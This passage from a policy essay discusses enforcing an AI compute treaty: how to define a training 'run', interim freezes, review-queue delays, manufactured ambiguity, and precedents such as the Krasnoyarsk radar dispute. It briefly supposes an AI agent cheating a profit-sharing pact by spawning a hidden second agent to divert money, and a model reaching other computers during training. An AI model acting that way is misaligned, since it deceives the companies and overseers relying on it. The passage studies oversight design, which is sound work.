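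The two overlapping caps remove most of the doubt about this case without a council. If the last three stages are separate from the first, they look like post-training, and each is four times over the lower cap. If they are part of the first general training, the four stages look like a single run, 60 per cent over the higher cap. To avoid both caps, the developer would have to argue that the later stages are separate runs and yet still belong to the first general training. The definition of such training leaves a little room for this argument, but it is much weaker than the one the developer could make under a plain cap on "runs".

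The draft also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before any run above 10^22 calculations. The question would therefore come up before the second stage began, and under this part of the draft a deadlock would keep the developer from starting that stage, because either government could refuse to sign.

Under a treaty with a plain cap and no prior approval, the case would go to the interpretive body. Suppose this is a council of 41 governments, and the developer's state and its rival may not vote. Of the other 39, 20 think the jobs were one run, 14 think they were four, and five abstain. If the enforcer's provisional reading that they were one run stands unless three-quarters of all members reject it, the developer's state is in breach. If a finding of breach needs two-thirds approval, the council makes no finding.

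The enforcer had put the probability of a breach at only 56 per cent, and it referred the case because it was not confident enough to decide. Disagreement among the governments should not turn that estimate into a conviction. With the values used earlier, clearing the state at that probability was also expected to do much less harm than a sanction. A deadlock over a serious penalty should therefore favour the accused. A request to examine the developer's logs should go ahead unless a large majority objects, as under the Convention, because a needless check does little harm.

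Neither rule suits the question of what "run" means. If a deadlock clears the developer, the word remains undefined, and other developers can split their training in the same way. The treaty should give this question to a panel with an odd number of members who may not abstain. Five members who must choose between two readings will always produce an answer. If they divide two, two and one among three readings, they can vote again on the leading two. The board of governments can then vote on the penalty.

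The panel also needs a deadline that fits the pace of training. Suppose the four stages start on days 0, 21, 42 and 63, and the rival complains on day 0. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the rival might have to wait 60 days before it could request a special session of the Conference on the ground that its doubt remained unresolved. The session could then take up to 30 more days to open. By day 90, the last stage would have been under way for almost four weeks. If the developer's state had five days to answer and the panel then had 14 days to rule, the decision would arrive by day 19, before the second stage began.

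The treaty also needs to state what happens if the panel misses its deadline. Silence should not count as a ruling for either side, because that side could then win by delaying the panel. The treaty could instead send the case to a reserve panel, whose members the parties had already chosen, and give it seven days to decide on the same file.

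## What the enforcer does while a case is pending

Even if the panel meets every deadline, nobody knows for days or weeks whether the conduct is lawful. In the four-run case, the developer has finished four stages and has chips, staff and data ready for a fifth. The interim rule determines whether it may start the fifth stage before the panel rules on what "run" means, and therefore who bears the burden of the wait.

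### Four interim rules for a fifth stage

The treaty could let the conduct continue until the ruling. The developer then loses nothing. But if the panel finds a breach, the model will already be more capable, and the developer may have published its weights, which no ruling can recall because anyone can copy them.

The treaty could instead require the enforcer to stop the conduct while the case is pending. Rented chips then sit idle, and a competitor may release a similar model first. A two-week pause is a nuisance, but a pause of several months could wipe out most of the project's value to the developer, even if the panel then clears the project.

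As a middle course, the enforcer can let the fifth stage go ahead under limits. Inspectors keep the weights in a sealed facility, and nobody may copy, publish or use the model before the ruling. Until then, the developer loses early sales, the rival has to tolerate the existence of a model it considers unlawful, and the parties pay for the inspectors.

The enforcer could also leave the training alone and apply a reversible provisional measure to the state, such as holding a deposit that it can later return with interest. It could instead delay a delivery of new chips, but that is less reversible than it looks, because the developer can't recover the three months it might spend without them.

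| Interim rule | Who loses if there was a breach | Who loses if there was none |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct continues | The rival, perhaps permanently | Nobody |
| The conduct stops | Only the party in breach | The developer, for every day of the wait |
| It continues under limits | The developer, which paid to train a model it must delete | The developer, through a later release |
| Provisional measure on the state | The rival, if the training itself does harm | The accused state, until the enforcer undoes the measure |

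Whether the enforcer should stop or continue depends on how long the ruling takes. On the scale used earlier, a missed breach counts as 50 units of harm, and the enforcer puts the probability of a breach at 56 per cent. Suppose that continuing would permanently release an unlawful model, which is as bad as a missed breach. The expected harm of continuing is then 0.56 × 50 = 28. If a needless pause does 0.5 units of harm a day, the expected harm of pausing is 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 a day, so pausing is better if the ruling comes within about 127 days. If the ruling took nearly 17 months, the average for an EU reference, pausing would do about four times as much expected harm as continuing.

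If sealing the weights cuts the harm of continuing from 50 to 2, the expected harm falls to about 1.1, and a pause becomes the worse choice after five days.

### The Kishenganga dam

Arbitrators faced a similar choice in 2011. India was building a hydroelectric plant in Kashmir on the Kishenganga, a river that flows into territory Pakistan controls. Pakistan argued that the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 forbade the plant, and asked the arbitrators to halt the work until they had ruled. The case depended mainly on treaty provisions that no tribunal had interpreted before.

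India replied that construction is always reversible, since any dam can let water through, and that a halt would add enormous costs in a region short of electricity. Pakistan answered that India was much less likely to demolish a dam than to hold off building one, and would later cite the expense of removing it.

In a unanimous order of 23 September 2011, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration as the tribunal's registry, the arbitrators compared India's construction schedule with their own timetable. They expected to rule in late 2012 or early 2013, and India had promised not to divert the river before 2015, so the diversion needed no order. But work in the riverbed was due to start within about two months. The arbitrators let India continue with the tunnels and the power house at its own risk, and with the dam's underground foundations. They prohibited only permanent works on or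 above the riverbed that might prevent the river from returning to its full natural flow. The two states had to inspect the site together and report any disagreement, and the arbitrators could revise the order at any time.

In February 2013 they lifted the halt and ruled that India could build the plant if it let a minimum flow of water through. India had lost more than a year of work on the dam, but work on the rest of the project had continued.

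India had wanted the arbitrators to require urgency and irreparable harm for interim measures, as the International Court of Justice does. The arbitrators declined because the Indus treaty has its own wording. They asked instead whether continued work would limit what they could later decide, or make their ruling prohibitively slow or expensive to carry out. This test would also suit an AI treaty, because it limits the interim rule to what the final ruling needs.

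Training under seal resembles the tunnels, because it costs the developer money but leaves the panel free to order the model's deletion. Publishing the weights or deploying the model resembles the dam. To address Pakistan's worry, the treaty should say that a developer who continues at its own risk may not later cite the money it spent as a reason to keep the model.

The comparison fails if training is dangerous, as Scher and colleagues believe it could be. An unfinished tunnel can't do anything, but a model that can use other computers during training might. Their draft lets the technical body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The pause has no time limit and lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. But either the United States or China can veto the body's decisions, so a pause in an American data centre would last only as long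 as the United States accepted it.

### Resolving every ambiguity in favour of more constraint

An early proposal for law-following AI, the idea that *Treaty-Following AI* later applied to treaties, would settle ambiguous cases in advance. In its example, two leading AI companies agree to share their profits and adopt common safety measures, so that neither has to race. One company fears that the other's AI agent will cheat, perhaps by creating a second agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques straight to the shareholders. Since the money would never pass through the company, the company could claim that it wasn't company profit. The proposed agreement resolves any ambiguity in its terms in favour of more constraints on the AI agents and the companies behind them, so if "profit" is ambiguous, the money counts as profit.

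This means an agent that searches for loopholes gains nothing by finding a second reading, and the enforcer can apply the clause in seconds without a council. Stopping a run by mistake is also usually easier to correct than letting a model out by mistake.

But the clause settles each ambiguity permanently, whereas an interim rule lasts only until the ruling. Suppose the enforcer applied the clause to the 300 doubtful cases a year in the earlier example, with their probabilities of breach spread evenly between 10 and 97.5 per cent. It would stop all 300, including about 140 in which the conduct was lawful.

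Governments would also fear vague terms. Under the traditional presumption, a state keeps whatever freedom it has not clearly given up. The clause reverses this, so a state that signed a ban on actions that "severely interfere" with sovereignty would give up any action that anyone could plausibly call severe interference. Its lawyers would demand a long list of exceptions or refuse the term. Negotiators often need vague terms to reach an agreement, so the clause could leave them with a narrower treaty or none.

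A rival could use the clause to obtain a freeze, because it would only have to show that its reading was arguable, and language models can easily produce arguable readings. The state that is ahead in AI loses most from each freeze, so the state behind it has the most to gain from accusations. If both sides accused each other freely, the effective cap would be well below the negotiated one.

The clause also doesn't resolve cases where each reading constrains something different. For example, if the fourth stage repairs a dangerous flaw, stopping it satisfies the cap but breaks the duty to repair.

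A narrower version would keep most of the benefit. While a case is pending, the enforcer could apply the constraint-favouring reading only to irreversible steps, for a fixed number of days, and only if by its own estimate the case is above the referral threshold, so that an accusation alone would not be enough.

### Provisional measures at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice calls its interim orders provisional measures. Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* lists five conditions for ordering them. The Court must appear to have jurisdiction, the right the applicant claims must be plausible, and the measure must be linked to that right. There must be a risk of irreparable harm, and the matter must be urgent. Verfassungsblog (2025) traces this structured test to Belgium v. Senegal, a 2009 case about putting Chad's former dictator on trial.

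Lawyers long disagreed about whether these orders were binding. In March 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen in Arizona. About a day later, the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him anyway. In its 2001 LaGrand judgment, the Court held for the first time that its provisional measures are binding.

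States have obeyed about half of the orders since then. Pakistan, for instance, held off executing an Indian prisoner while India's case was pending (The Journal, 2024), but Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine after the Court ordered it to stop in 2022. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) contrasts that rate of obedience with states' perfect record of submitting compliance reports when the Court asks for them. Writing a report is much easier than ending a war, so the reporting record is weak evidence that states would accept a burdensome freeze.

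The 50 per cent figure is a poor measure of what the orders achieve. Some governments would have behaved well without an order, and others obey only in part. The mix of cases may also have changed, since Saengkrai and Yüksel report in *The LaGrand effect* that observers have noticed more requests since the 2001 judgment. Some applicants want an order mainly for publicity or to put pressure on the other side. Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, argues that an order can matter even when a state ignores it, because other governments and domestic litigants can cite it. He wrote this ten days after the Gaza order, so it was mostly a prediction.

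An interim order can also bind a state that later wins. Alexianu stresses that a claim can be plausible without being probable, and mentions Equatorial Guinea v. France, in which the Court granted measures against France but eventually ruled in its favor. In Ukraine's case, the Court later found it lacked jurisdiction over two core claims. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the order to suspend military operations probably lapsed at that point, but that the duty not to aggravate the dispute probably survived. An AI treaty should state when each interim duty ends.

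A stricter test can reduce the number of requests. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights limited interim measures to exceptional cases with an imminent risk of irreparable harm. According to Beamguard's article, the court granted 1,419 requests and dismissed 359 that year, then granted 371 and dismissed 347 in 2024. The share dismissed rose from a fifth to nearly half, and the combined total fell by about 60 per cent, although other changes in the caseload may explain part of the fall.

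### What the enforcer could apply itself

An enforcer could check most of the International Court's conditions without human help. It can usually establish jurisdiction by looking up whether the state has joined the treaty and whether the clause is in force. If it refers a case because of its own doubt, the plausibility condition is already met, because it makes such referrals only when neither reading is clearly right. If a party requested the referral, the enforcer might give that party's reading only a 3 per cent chance of being right. It could then refuse the freeze but still refer the question.

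The enforcer can judge urgency just by comparing dates, as in the Kishenganga case. If the panel must rule by day 19 and the developer doesn't plan to publish its weights until day 60, the enforcer doesn't need to freeze anything.

Irreparable harm is harder to define in advance. The parties can list irreversible steps, such as publishing weights or moving them to an undeclared computer, but developers will find steps that the list omits. For example, while the case is pending, the developer might use the sealed model's answers to train a second model. Deleting the first model would then achieve little, because the second could do much of what the first could do. A person should decide whether to freeze a step like this, and should also weigh the cost to the developer, as India asked the arbitrators to do.

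The treaty could therefore let the enforcer freeze listed steps immediately for 72 hours, while a duty judge from the panel decides whether to extend, change or lift the freeze. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights similarly take turns deciding urgent requests without an oral hearing. Since the freeze would apply to every listed step, the enforcer would not need to decide how much any particular model was worth.

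The enforcer should also record its answer on every condition. Beamguard criticises the International Court for discussing only one or two conditions in three recent refusals. The Court's approach is defensible because a request fails if any one condition is missing. But a complete record takes a machine almost no effort and helps the next applicant know what to expect.

Unlike the Court, an enforcer that controlled the chips could carry out a freeze without the state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, to discourage withdrawal. An interim rule would need a shutdown that can be reversed.

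### How long a case waits

The simplest queue formula gives the average time from referral to ruling:

average time = 1 ÷ (cases the body can decide a year − cases it receives a year)

If a body can decide 320 cases a year and receives 300, each case takes about 18 days, or 1/20 of a year. The hearing takes just over one of those days, and the case spends the rest waiting.

| Cases received a year | Average time to a ruling | Average number pending |
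|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5 days | 3 |
| 280 | 9 days | 7 |
| 300 | 18 days | 15 |
| 310 | 36 days | 31 |
| 320 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A queue forms even though the body could decide more cases than it receives, because it can't use its idle days to decide cases that haven't arrived yet. The closer the number of cases it receives is to the number it could decide, the less spare time it has to clear the backlog from a busy spell. At 310 cases, ten more than before, the average time doubles, and at 320 the body has no spare time.

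The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that hearing times vary randomly, with many short hearings and a few very long ones, and that one body hears one case at a time in order of arrival. If every hearing took the same time, the average at 300 cases would be about 10 days. The average would be longer if cases arrived in clusters, for instance because several developers had adopted the same new technique.

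Some cases would take much longer than the average. Under the same assumptions, one in twenty would take more than 55 days. If the treaty required a ruling within 14 days, the body would miss the deadline in 46 per cent of cases. To meet it in 95 per cent of cases, the body would need capacity for about 378 cases a year, and would have no cases to hear for about a fifth of the time. Finance ministries may object to paying judges for idle time, but without spare capacity the body would often miss the deadline.

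### Ways to shorten the queue

Extra capacity helps most when the body is nearly full. Raising it from 320 to 340 cases a year would cut the average time from 18 days to 9. The cheapest way to do this is usually to let three-member chambers hear ordinary cases in parallel. But chambers might disagree about whether linked jobs are a single run, and the full panel would have to resolve such conflicts, which takes up some of the time saved.

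Grouping similar cases reduces the panel's caseload. If 30 of the 300 cases repeat a question already before the panel, hearing them together cuts the average wait to about a week. But the developer in the lead case may argue it badly, and the result would bind the other developers too. They should be able to submit short written arguments, and to ask for a separate hearing if their facts differ.

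An urgent track adds no capacity, but it delays the other cases only slightly if few cases use it. Suppose 30 of the 300 cases go to the front of the queue. They take just over two days on average, and the others take 20 days instead of 18. If half the cases were urgent, those would take about three days and the rest 33. The treaty should therefore reserve the track for cases in which somebody is about to take an irreversible step. A hearing within hours also favours the side with the better AI lawyer. The proposal for the two companies would bar each from using AI in a dispute unless the other had free and equal access to it, and that rule would be most useful in these urgent hearings.

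A default answer at the deadline could settle which limits apply while the case is pending, but it should not settle what the treaty means, because one side could then win by delay. Limits on reversible conduct would lapse at the deadline, and the freeze on irreversible steps would stay in place while the reserve panel takes over. If the developer causes a delay, for example by handing over its logs late, the limits should last that much longer.

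A referral threshold that rises with the backlog, like the one Saketos and colleagues worked out, also shortens the queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) proposes a similar rule for platforms where AI sends some posts to human moderators. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Moderators can be more useful on a kind of post that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful than on the most borderline kinds, because they can pick out the harmful posts and the AI can't. A treaty council should likewise give priority to cases where a hearing is likely to change the outcome.

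*Queue & AI* (2026) describes how a moving threshold lets more of the machine's work go out unchecked when the queue is long. A backlog then changes which errors people catch as well as when they catch them, which is another reason to move the threshold only for warnings and other small matters.

The parties could also charge for entry to the review queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that limiting how much work reviewers do in each period doesn't limit the backlog, since cases can still arrive faster than reviewers clear them. It suggests adjusting the cost of admission like a congestion charge. An AI treaty could give each state several free requests a year and charge for more, while the enforcer's own referrals stayed free. But rich states could still afford more requests. A second queue could also form at the registry if it had to check every request before admitting it.

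### Whether people are too slow

A more basic objection is that no council can keep up with AI systems. An agent can take millions of actions in 18 days and may have moved on to something else by the time a council rules on one of them.

However, only irreversible steps need an immediate answer, and the enforcer can answer "not yet" in milliseconds. The developer can continue training under seal while the panel takes 18 days to decide what "run" means, and the panel can still order the model's deletion afterwards. The AI system's speed matters much less if it can't publish, copy or deploy anything while it waits.

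This works only if waiting is safe. If an outsider is exploiting a flaw in a model, a freeze on repairs could do permanent damage, so the treaty should let developers make defensive repairs immediately and have the panel review them afterwards. Reversible steps can also add up to something hard to reverse. A developer that never publishes its weights might still sell access to the model, and after six months a thousand hospitals might depend on it. The panel could order a shutdown, but would be reluctant to. The interim rule should therefore limit how many customers a disputed model may serve.

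The hardest cases involve agents whose ordinary work consists of irreversible steps. An agent can't take back an email or a payment, and freezing every such step would make it useless. The list of steps to freeze should cover only those that could do serious harm, such as an attack on another state's computers. But if the dispute is about whether an operation counts as an attack, and the operation takes four minutes, a wrong decision to allow it can't be undone. The parties would have to define an attack precisely before signing, or accept that the enforcer will sometimes block lawful operations.

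## When a party makes a case ambiguous on purpose

Any interim rule lets someone benefit from the wait for a ruling. If the developer may keep training until the panel rules on "run", even a developer that expects to lose gains some extra weeks of training. A party can therefore benefit from *manufactured ambiguity*, which is conduct or argument designed to make a clear case look doubtful so that it is referred. Under the thresholds worked out earlier, the enforcer imposes a sanction only when it puts the probability of a breach above 97.5 per cent. A party facing a near-certain sanction needs only to bring that figure down to 97 per cent, which it can do without convincing anyone that it is right.

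### Ways to create doubt

A party can deliberately act in a way that makes it unclear whether a rule applies. The developer in the four-run case may have trained in stages because its engineers wanted to check the model between stages, or because a lawyer noticed that the treaty caps "runs". The logs would look the same either way.

A party can also create ambiguity by reinterpreting the treaty's wording instead of changing its own conduct. Suppose that for ten years a government has counted restarted jobs as one run. When it wants to train a larger model, it announces that "run" never covered a training method invented after the treaty took effect.

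If a case is ambiguous because a party is withholding facts, more evidence would resolve it. For example, a developer might argue about the meaning of "run" while refusing to hand over the logs that show whether its third job started from fresh weights. The enforcer should demand those logs before it refers the case.

A party can flood the interpretive body with requests so that the case it cares about takes longer to decide. This works even if the requests are poorly argued. Language models make such requests easy to write, and in the queue described earlier, ten more cases a year raise the average wait from 18 days to 36.

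An accuser can use the same methods. If the disputed conduct must stop during a referral, a state can invent doubt about something its rival is doing lawfully and benefit for as long as the referral lasts.

A party may also shape documents or data to raise or lower a model's confidence. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a party or an outsider could corrupt records of state practice, which show how governments have applied a treaty and which the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider. These records are scattered, whereas the parties can keep one certified copy of the treaty's text. False evidence of widespread practice might even be mistaken for proof of a new rule of customary law that overrides the treaty. The article suggests that AI agents could rely only on authenticated records of practice under the treaty they are applying. An enforcer with that restriction would be harder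 to mislead, but it would ignore genuine practice that nobody had authenticated.

### What the wait is worth

Suppose a developer earns 1 unit a day from contested conduct that may continue until the case is decided, and there is a 60 per cent chance of a 50-unit penalty. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 50 = 30 units, so the conduct is profitable if the wait exceeds 30 days. The developer expects to lose 12 units if the wait is 18 days and to gain 6 if it is 36. Ten extra cases a year, which lengthen the wait from 18 days to 36, are therefore enough to make the tactic profitable, and the developer could file them itself.

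| Rule while the case is pending | Result at 18 days | Result at 36 days | Pays when the wait exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct continues | −12 | +6 | 30 days |
| Conduct continues, and a losing developer repays its gain | −22.8 | −15.6 | 75 days |
| Conduct continues, and a losing developer repays 1.67 times its gain | −30 | −30 | Never |
| Conduct stops | −30 | −30 | Never |

Making a losing developer repay its gain doesn't remove the incentive, because the developer keeps its gain in the 40 per cent of cases that it wins. To remove the incentive however long the wait, the treaty must charge a losing developer 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 units, for each unit gained. Stopping the conduct also removes the incentive, because the developer earns nothing while it waits.

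These figures compare the tactic with obeying the treaty, but a developer that has already committed a clear breach would otherwise face the penalty of 50 at once. If it can create doubt, its expected penalty falls to 30, even if it stops the conduct and gains no time. An interim rule can therefore discourage a party from planning an ambiguous breach, but it can't discourage one from inventing an argument that a clear breach was ambiguous.

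Freezing the conduct also gives the rival a reason to accuse. Suppose each day of the freeze is worth 1 unit to the rival, and its accusation has only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. If accusing is free, the rival gains from the first day. If a failed accuser must pay 1 unit for each day of the freeze, an 18-day freeze still brings the rival 18 units at an expected cost of 16.2. The charge must exceed about 1.11 units a day before the rival can expect to lose money by accusing.

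### A commission that could discuss but not decide

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each feared it would have to build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Both governments later faced accusations of stretching the treaty, and the two disputes show how deliberate ambiguity works between rivals.

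Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The Commission could also agree on procedures for dismantling weapons and consider amendments. Each government sent a commissioner and a team of experts, who met in private every spring and autumn.

The Commission could resolve a doubt only when both governments wanted it to. It had no judges, and neither government could outvote the other. Both supplied information voluntarily, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the Commission could not impose sanctions.

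For about a decade, the United States and the Soviet Union usually resolved suspected arms control violations by discussing them. When the United States suspected that the Soviet Union was building new missile silos, which an agreement between them prohibited, Soviet officials said the structures were command centres and eventually laid out their parts where American satellites could see them. The United States also suspected that the Soviet Union was testing air-defence radars for use against missiles. The activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of such tests. According to an official American summary reproduced by the Danish site Fredsakademiet, in every case the United States had raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information allayed American concern.

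Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration played down the Commission's role between 1981 and 1985. In the same period, public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983, American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reports that work had been going on for several years and that the Soviet Union must have planned the radar at least five years earlier.

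Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, because a large radar deep inside a country could help direct a nationwide missile defence and takes years to build. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

The United States raised the radar in the Commission that autumn. The Soviet government replied that the station would track objects in space, and the treaty did not limit radars built for that purpose. The defence was well chosen, because the radar's legality depended on its purpose, which its owner knew best. But the radar had the same basic design as other Soviet early-warning stations. In *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, Gertz describes a classified American report from 1984 which concluded that the radar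 filled "the last remaining gap" in Soviet warning coverage and could not track space launches.

The Commission had no means of deciding between these accounts. A British minister told the House of Lords on 18 December 1986 that the Commission's proceedings were confidential and that Washington had received no satisfactory answer (Hansard, 1986). Six days later Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty. He added that the Americans disputed the explanations about space.

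The Soviet government publicly offered a series of bargains. In 1985 it proposed to stop construction if the United States gave up its early-warning radars in Greenland and England. In September 1987 it let an American congressional team tour the site. That month, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything. Construction stopped in October.

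In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that he still denied any violation and said the radar was for tracking "space objects". Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later proposed turning the radar into an international space centre. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, telling American officials that it would be a pity to dismantle a radar that both countries could use for peaceful purposes.

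The United States insisted that the radar be dismantled unconditionally. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it said that even a complete construction freeze was not enough and that it would conclude no further strategic arms agreements while the radar existed. The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it without conditions. The following month, six years after the dispute began, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly" violated the treaty.

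The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) quotes Shevardnadze saying that the leadership took some time to learn the whole truth, and reports that he implied the military had misled it. His account may be partly true, but Katayev's note shows that at least one official had acknowledged the breach almost three years before the government did. By July 1988, when Karpov was still denying the breach, the government was defending a position that some of its own staff knew was false.

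The Soviet Union gained little from the delay because it never finished the radar. If the station had begun operating in 1987, as American analysts expected, Moscow would have gained more from each further day of argument. Meanwhile, the dispute held up an arms agreement that Moscow wanted. It also helped the accuser, the United States. The Reagan administration cited the radar as a reason to build its own missile defence, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*.

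The breach was real, but Soviet planners may have chosen Krasnoyarsk mainly to save money. Building legally in north-eastern Siberia would have required one or even two radars far from major transport routes. The Krasnoyarsk radar's low frequency and unprotected buildings also made it a poor choice for directing a missile defence in a nuclear war.

### The 1985 reinterpretation

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for a nationwide defence against nuclear missiles. His Strategic Defense Initiative explored lasers and other new weapons, some for use in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty forbade developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components that were based at sea, in the air or in space, or mobile on land. On 6 October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the ban on development and testing did not cover new technologies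 such as lasers.

The argument depended on Article II, which defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read this list as complete and concluded that Article V did not apply to lasers, which were not on it. A separate agreed statement required the two governments to discuss limits on future systems "based on other physical principles" before deploying them. Sofaer argued that this statement would be redundant if the treaty already covered such systems. He also claimed that Soviet negotiators had refused to limit future technologies. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended his conclusion, arguing that the text was at best ambiguous and clearly treated advanced technologies differently from traditional ones.

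The word "currently" is hard to reconcile with a complete list. The negotiating record also counts against Sofaer's reading. In September 1971 Karpov, who would later defend the Krasnoyarsk radar, agreed with an American negotiator that the wording of Article V covered "any type of present or future components". That December, an American negotiator reminded his Soviet counterparts that there could be future systems and proposed the word "currently", which they accepted. The negotiators settled the agreed statement before they had finished the article it supplemented, so it was not redundant at the time. For thirteen years both governments had applied the ban to all technologies. Every senior American negotiator of the treaty except Paul Nitze rejected the new reading, and Nitze had publicly supported the old one five months earlier.

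The Commission did not resolve this dispute either. Within days of the announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz called the broad reading "fully justified" but said that tests would follow the narrow one for the time being. After reports in early 1987 that the administration might change this, Congress voted to prohibit tests beyond the narrow reading and renewed the restriction in later years. The interim rule came from Congress, which controlled the American budget, and Moscow could not have relied in advance on Congress to impose it.

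The Defense Department also tried to extend the new reading, arguing that any component based on new technology exempted the whole system from the ban, including its conventional mobile parts. Nitze objected that this would make the ban easy to circumvent.

The Soviet Union refused for nearly four years to sign a strategic arms treaty without an agreement on the ABM Treaty's meaning, then dropped the condition in September 1989. The next president, George Bush, kept the broad reading. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow one in July 1993, almost eight years after McFarlane's announcement, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The broad reading permitted no test that the narrow one forbade, but it delayed an arms agreement and damaged trust.

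A panel with 14 days to rule could have answered this question of meaning if the United States had handed over the negotiating record, which it at first withheld even from its own Senate. Resolving the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar would have required inspecting the site as well as interpreting the treaty.

### How it would show in the data

John Rhinelander, legal adviser to the American negotiators in 1972, said he could not tell whether the reinterpretation came from hasty and shabby research or a deliberate attempt to rewrite history. An AI enforcer would have the same difficulty, because it would see a party's argument and conduct but not the reasons for them.

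Some patterns would still justify a closer look. Auditors might find an unusual number of training runs just below the cap, or jobs that a developer had split with no engineering benefit. A party might change its interpretation just before it needed the new one, or replace each explanation as soon as somebody refuted it. Requests from one state might rise sharply before it began something questionable.

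Each pattern can have an innocent cause. Many drivers travel just below a speed limit to obey it. A developer may stop a job because a machine fails. Governments often examine a clause closely only when a project depends on it, so an honest new reading may come at a convenient time. A state that trains more models will have more genuine questions, so auditors should compare requests per training run, not total requests.

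Auditors could also check whether a government rejects a rival's explanation and later uses it. When Russia complained about an American-backed radar at Vardø in Norway, American and Norwegian officials replied that it only tracked space debris. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty* quotes a Russian general who found this "especially outrageous" after the American demands over Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union had given a similar explanation for its radar there, and the United States had rejected it. But the explanation could have been false for one radar and true for the other, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove bad faith.

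A sign that a party has made a case ambiguous on purpose is a reason to investigate but a poor basis for punishment, because even a fairly reliable sign would flag mostly honest parties. Suppose that 30 of the 300 cases referred each year are deliberately ambiguous, and that a certain pattern appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the honest ones. Auditors would flag 24 deliberate cases and 54 honest ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged cases would be deliberate. If they also required a second, independent sign that was equally reliable, they would flag about 19 deliberate cases but still about 11 honest ones.

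### Counter-measures and honest parties

**Penalties for frivolous requests.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Council reject abusive inspection requests and consider making the requesting state pay. Fining every failed request would deter honest states too. Suppose a successful request is worth 20 to a state and a failed one brings a fine of 10. The state gains on average only if its chance of success is above one in three. A state with a 30 per cent chance would stay silent, even though its case is doubtful enough for the enforcer to refer. Fines should therefore apply only when a request has no plausible basis or when the party knew that its facts were false. They should also rise with repeated abuse, because a rich state could willingly pay a fixed fine to gain a delay.

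A party that controls the decisive facts should have to produce them. Under this rule, the Soviet Union would have had to explain why a space-tracking station needed that design, site and direction, and could not have relied on American uncertainty. The rule would be hard on an honest state with military secrets, so neutral inspectors could examine the evidence confidentially. Because no state can prove that it has no hidden purpose, the treaty could list the records that are enough to meet the burden of proof. Drafters could also base exemptions on features that inspectors can measure instead of on purpose.

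A party that departs from its own settled practice should likewise have to follow the old reading until the panel accepts the new one. This rule would have stopped the United States from testing under the broad interpretation even if Congress had done nothing. A government that had honestly misunderstood the treaty would also have to wait, but it would already have followed the old reading for years, so a few more weeks would usually do it little harm.

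A developer should be able to ask the panel for advance clearance of a planned run. If the panel approves the plan, the developer should be safe from penalties as long as it described the plan truthfully and keeps to it. This suits honest developers best, because they get certainty in exchange for a short delay. The agreed statement on future ABM systems likewise required discussion before deployment. However, clearance reveals plans to the panel, and possibly to a competitor, and every request adds to the queue. A developer might also submit successive variations to find the weakest version that the panel will accept. The treaty could require clearance only for unusual, expensive or irreversible projects, and the panel could publish its answers without commercial details so that others need not ask again.

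**Recovery of gains.** Taking back what a party gained from a breach doesn't require proof of motive. The Bush administration wanted the Soviet Union to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar so completely that building a new one would take as long as starting from scratch. An AI treaty could similarly require a developer to delete an unlawful model and anything trained on its answers. But the developer's engineers would remember what they had learned, and the developer might have to pay a fee in place of gains that nobody could measure.

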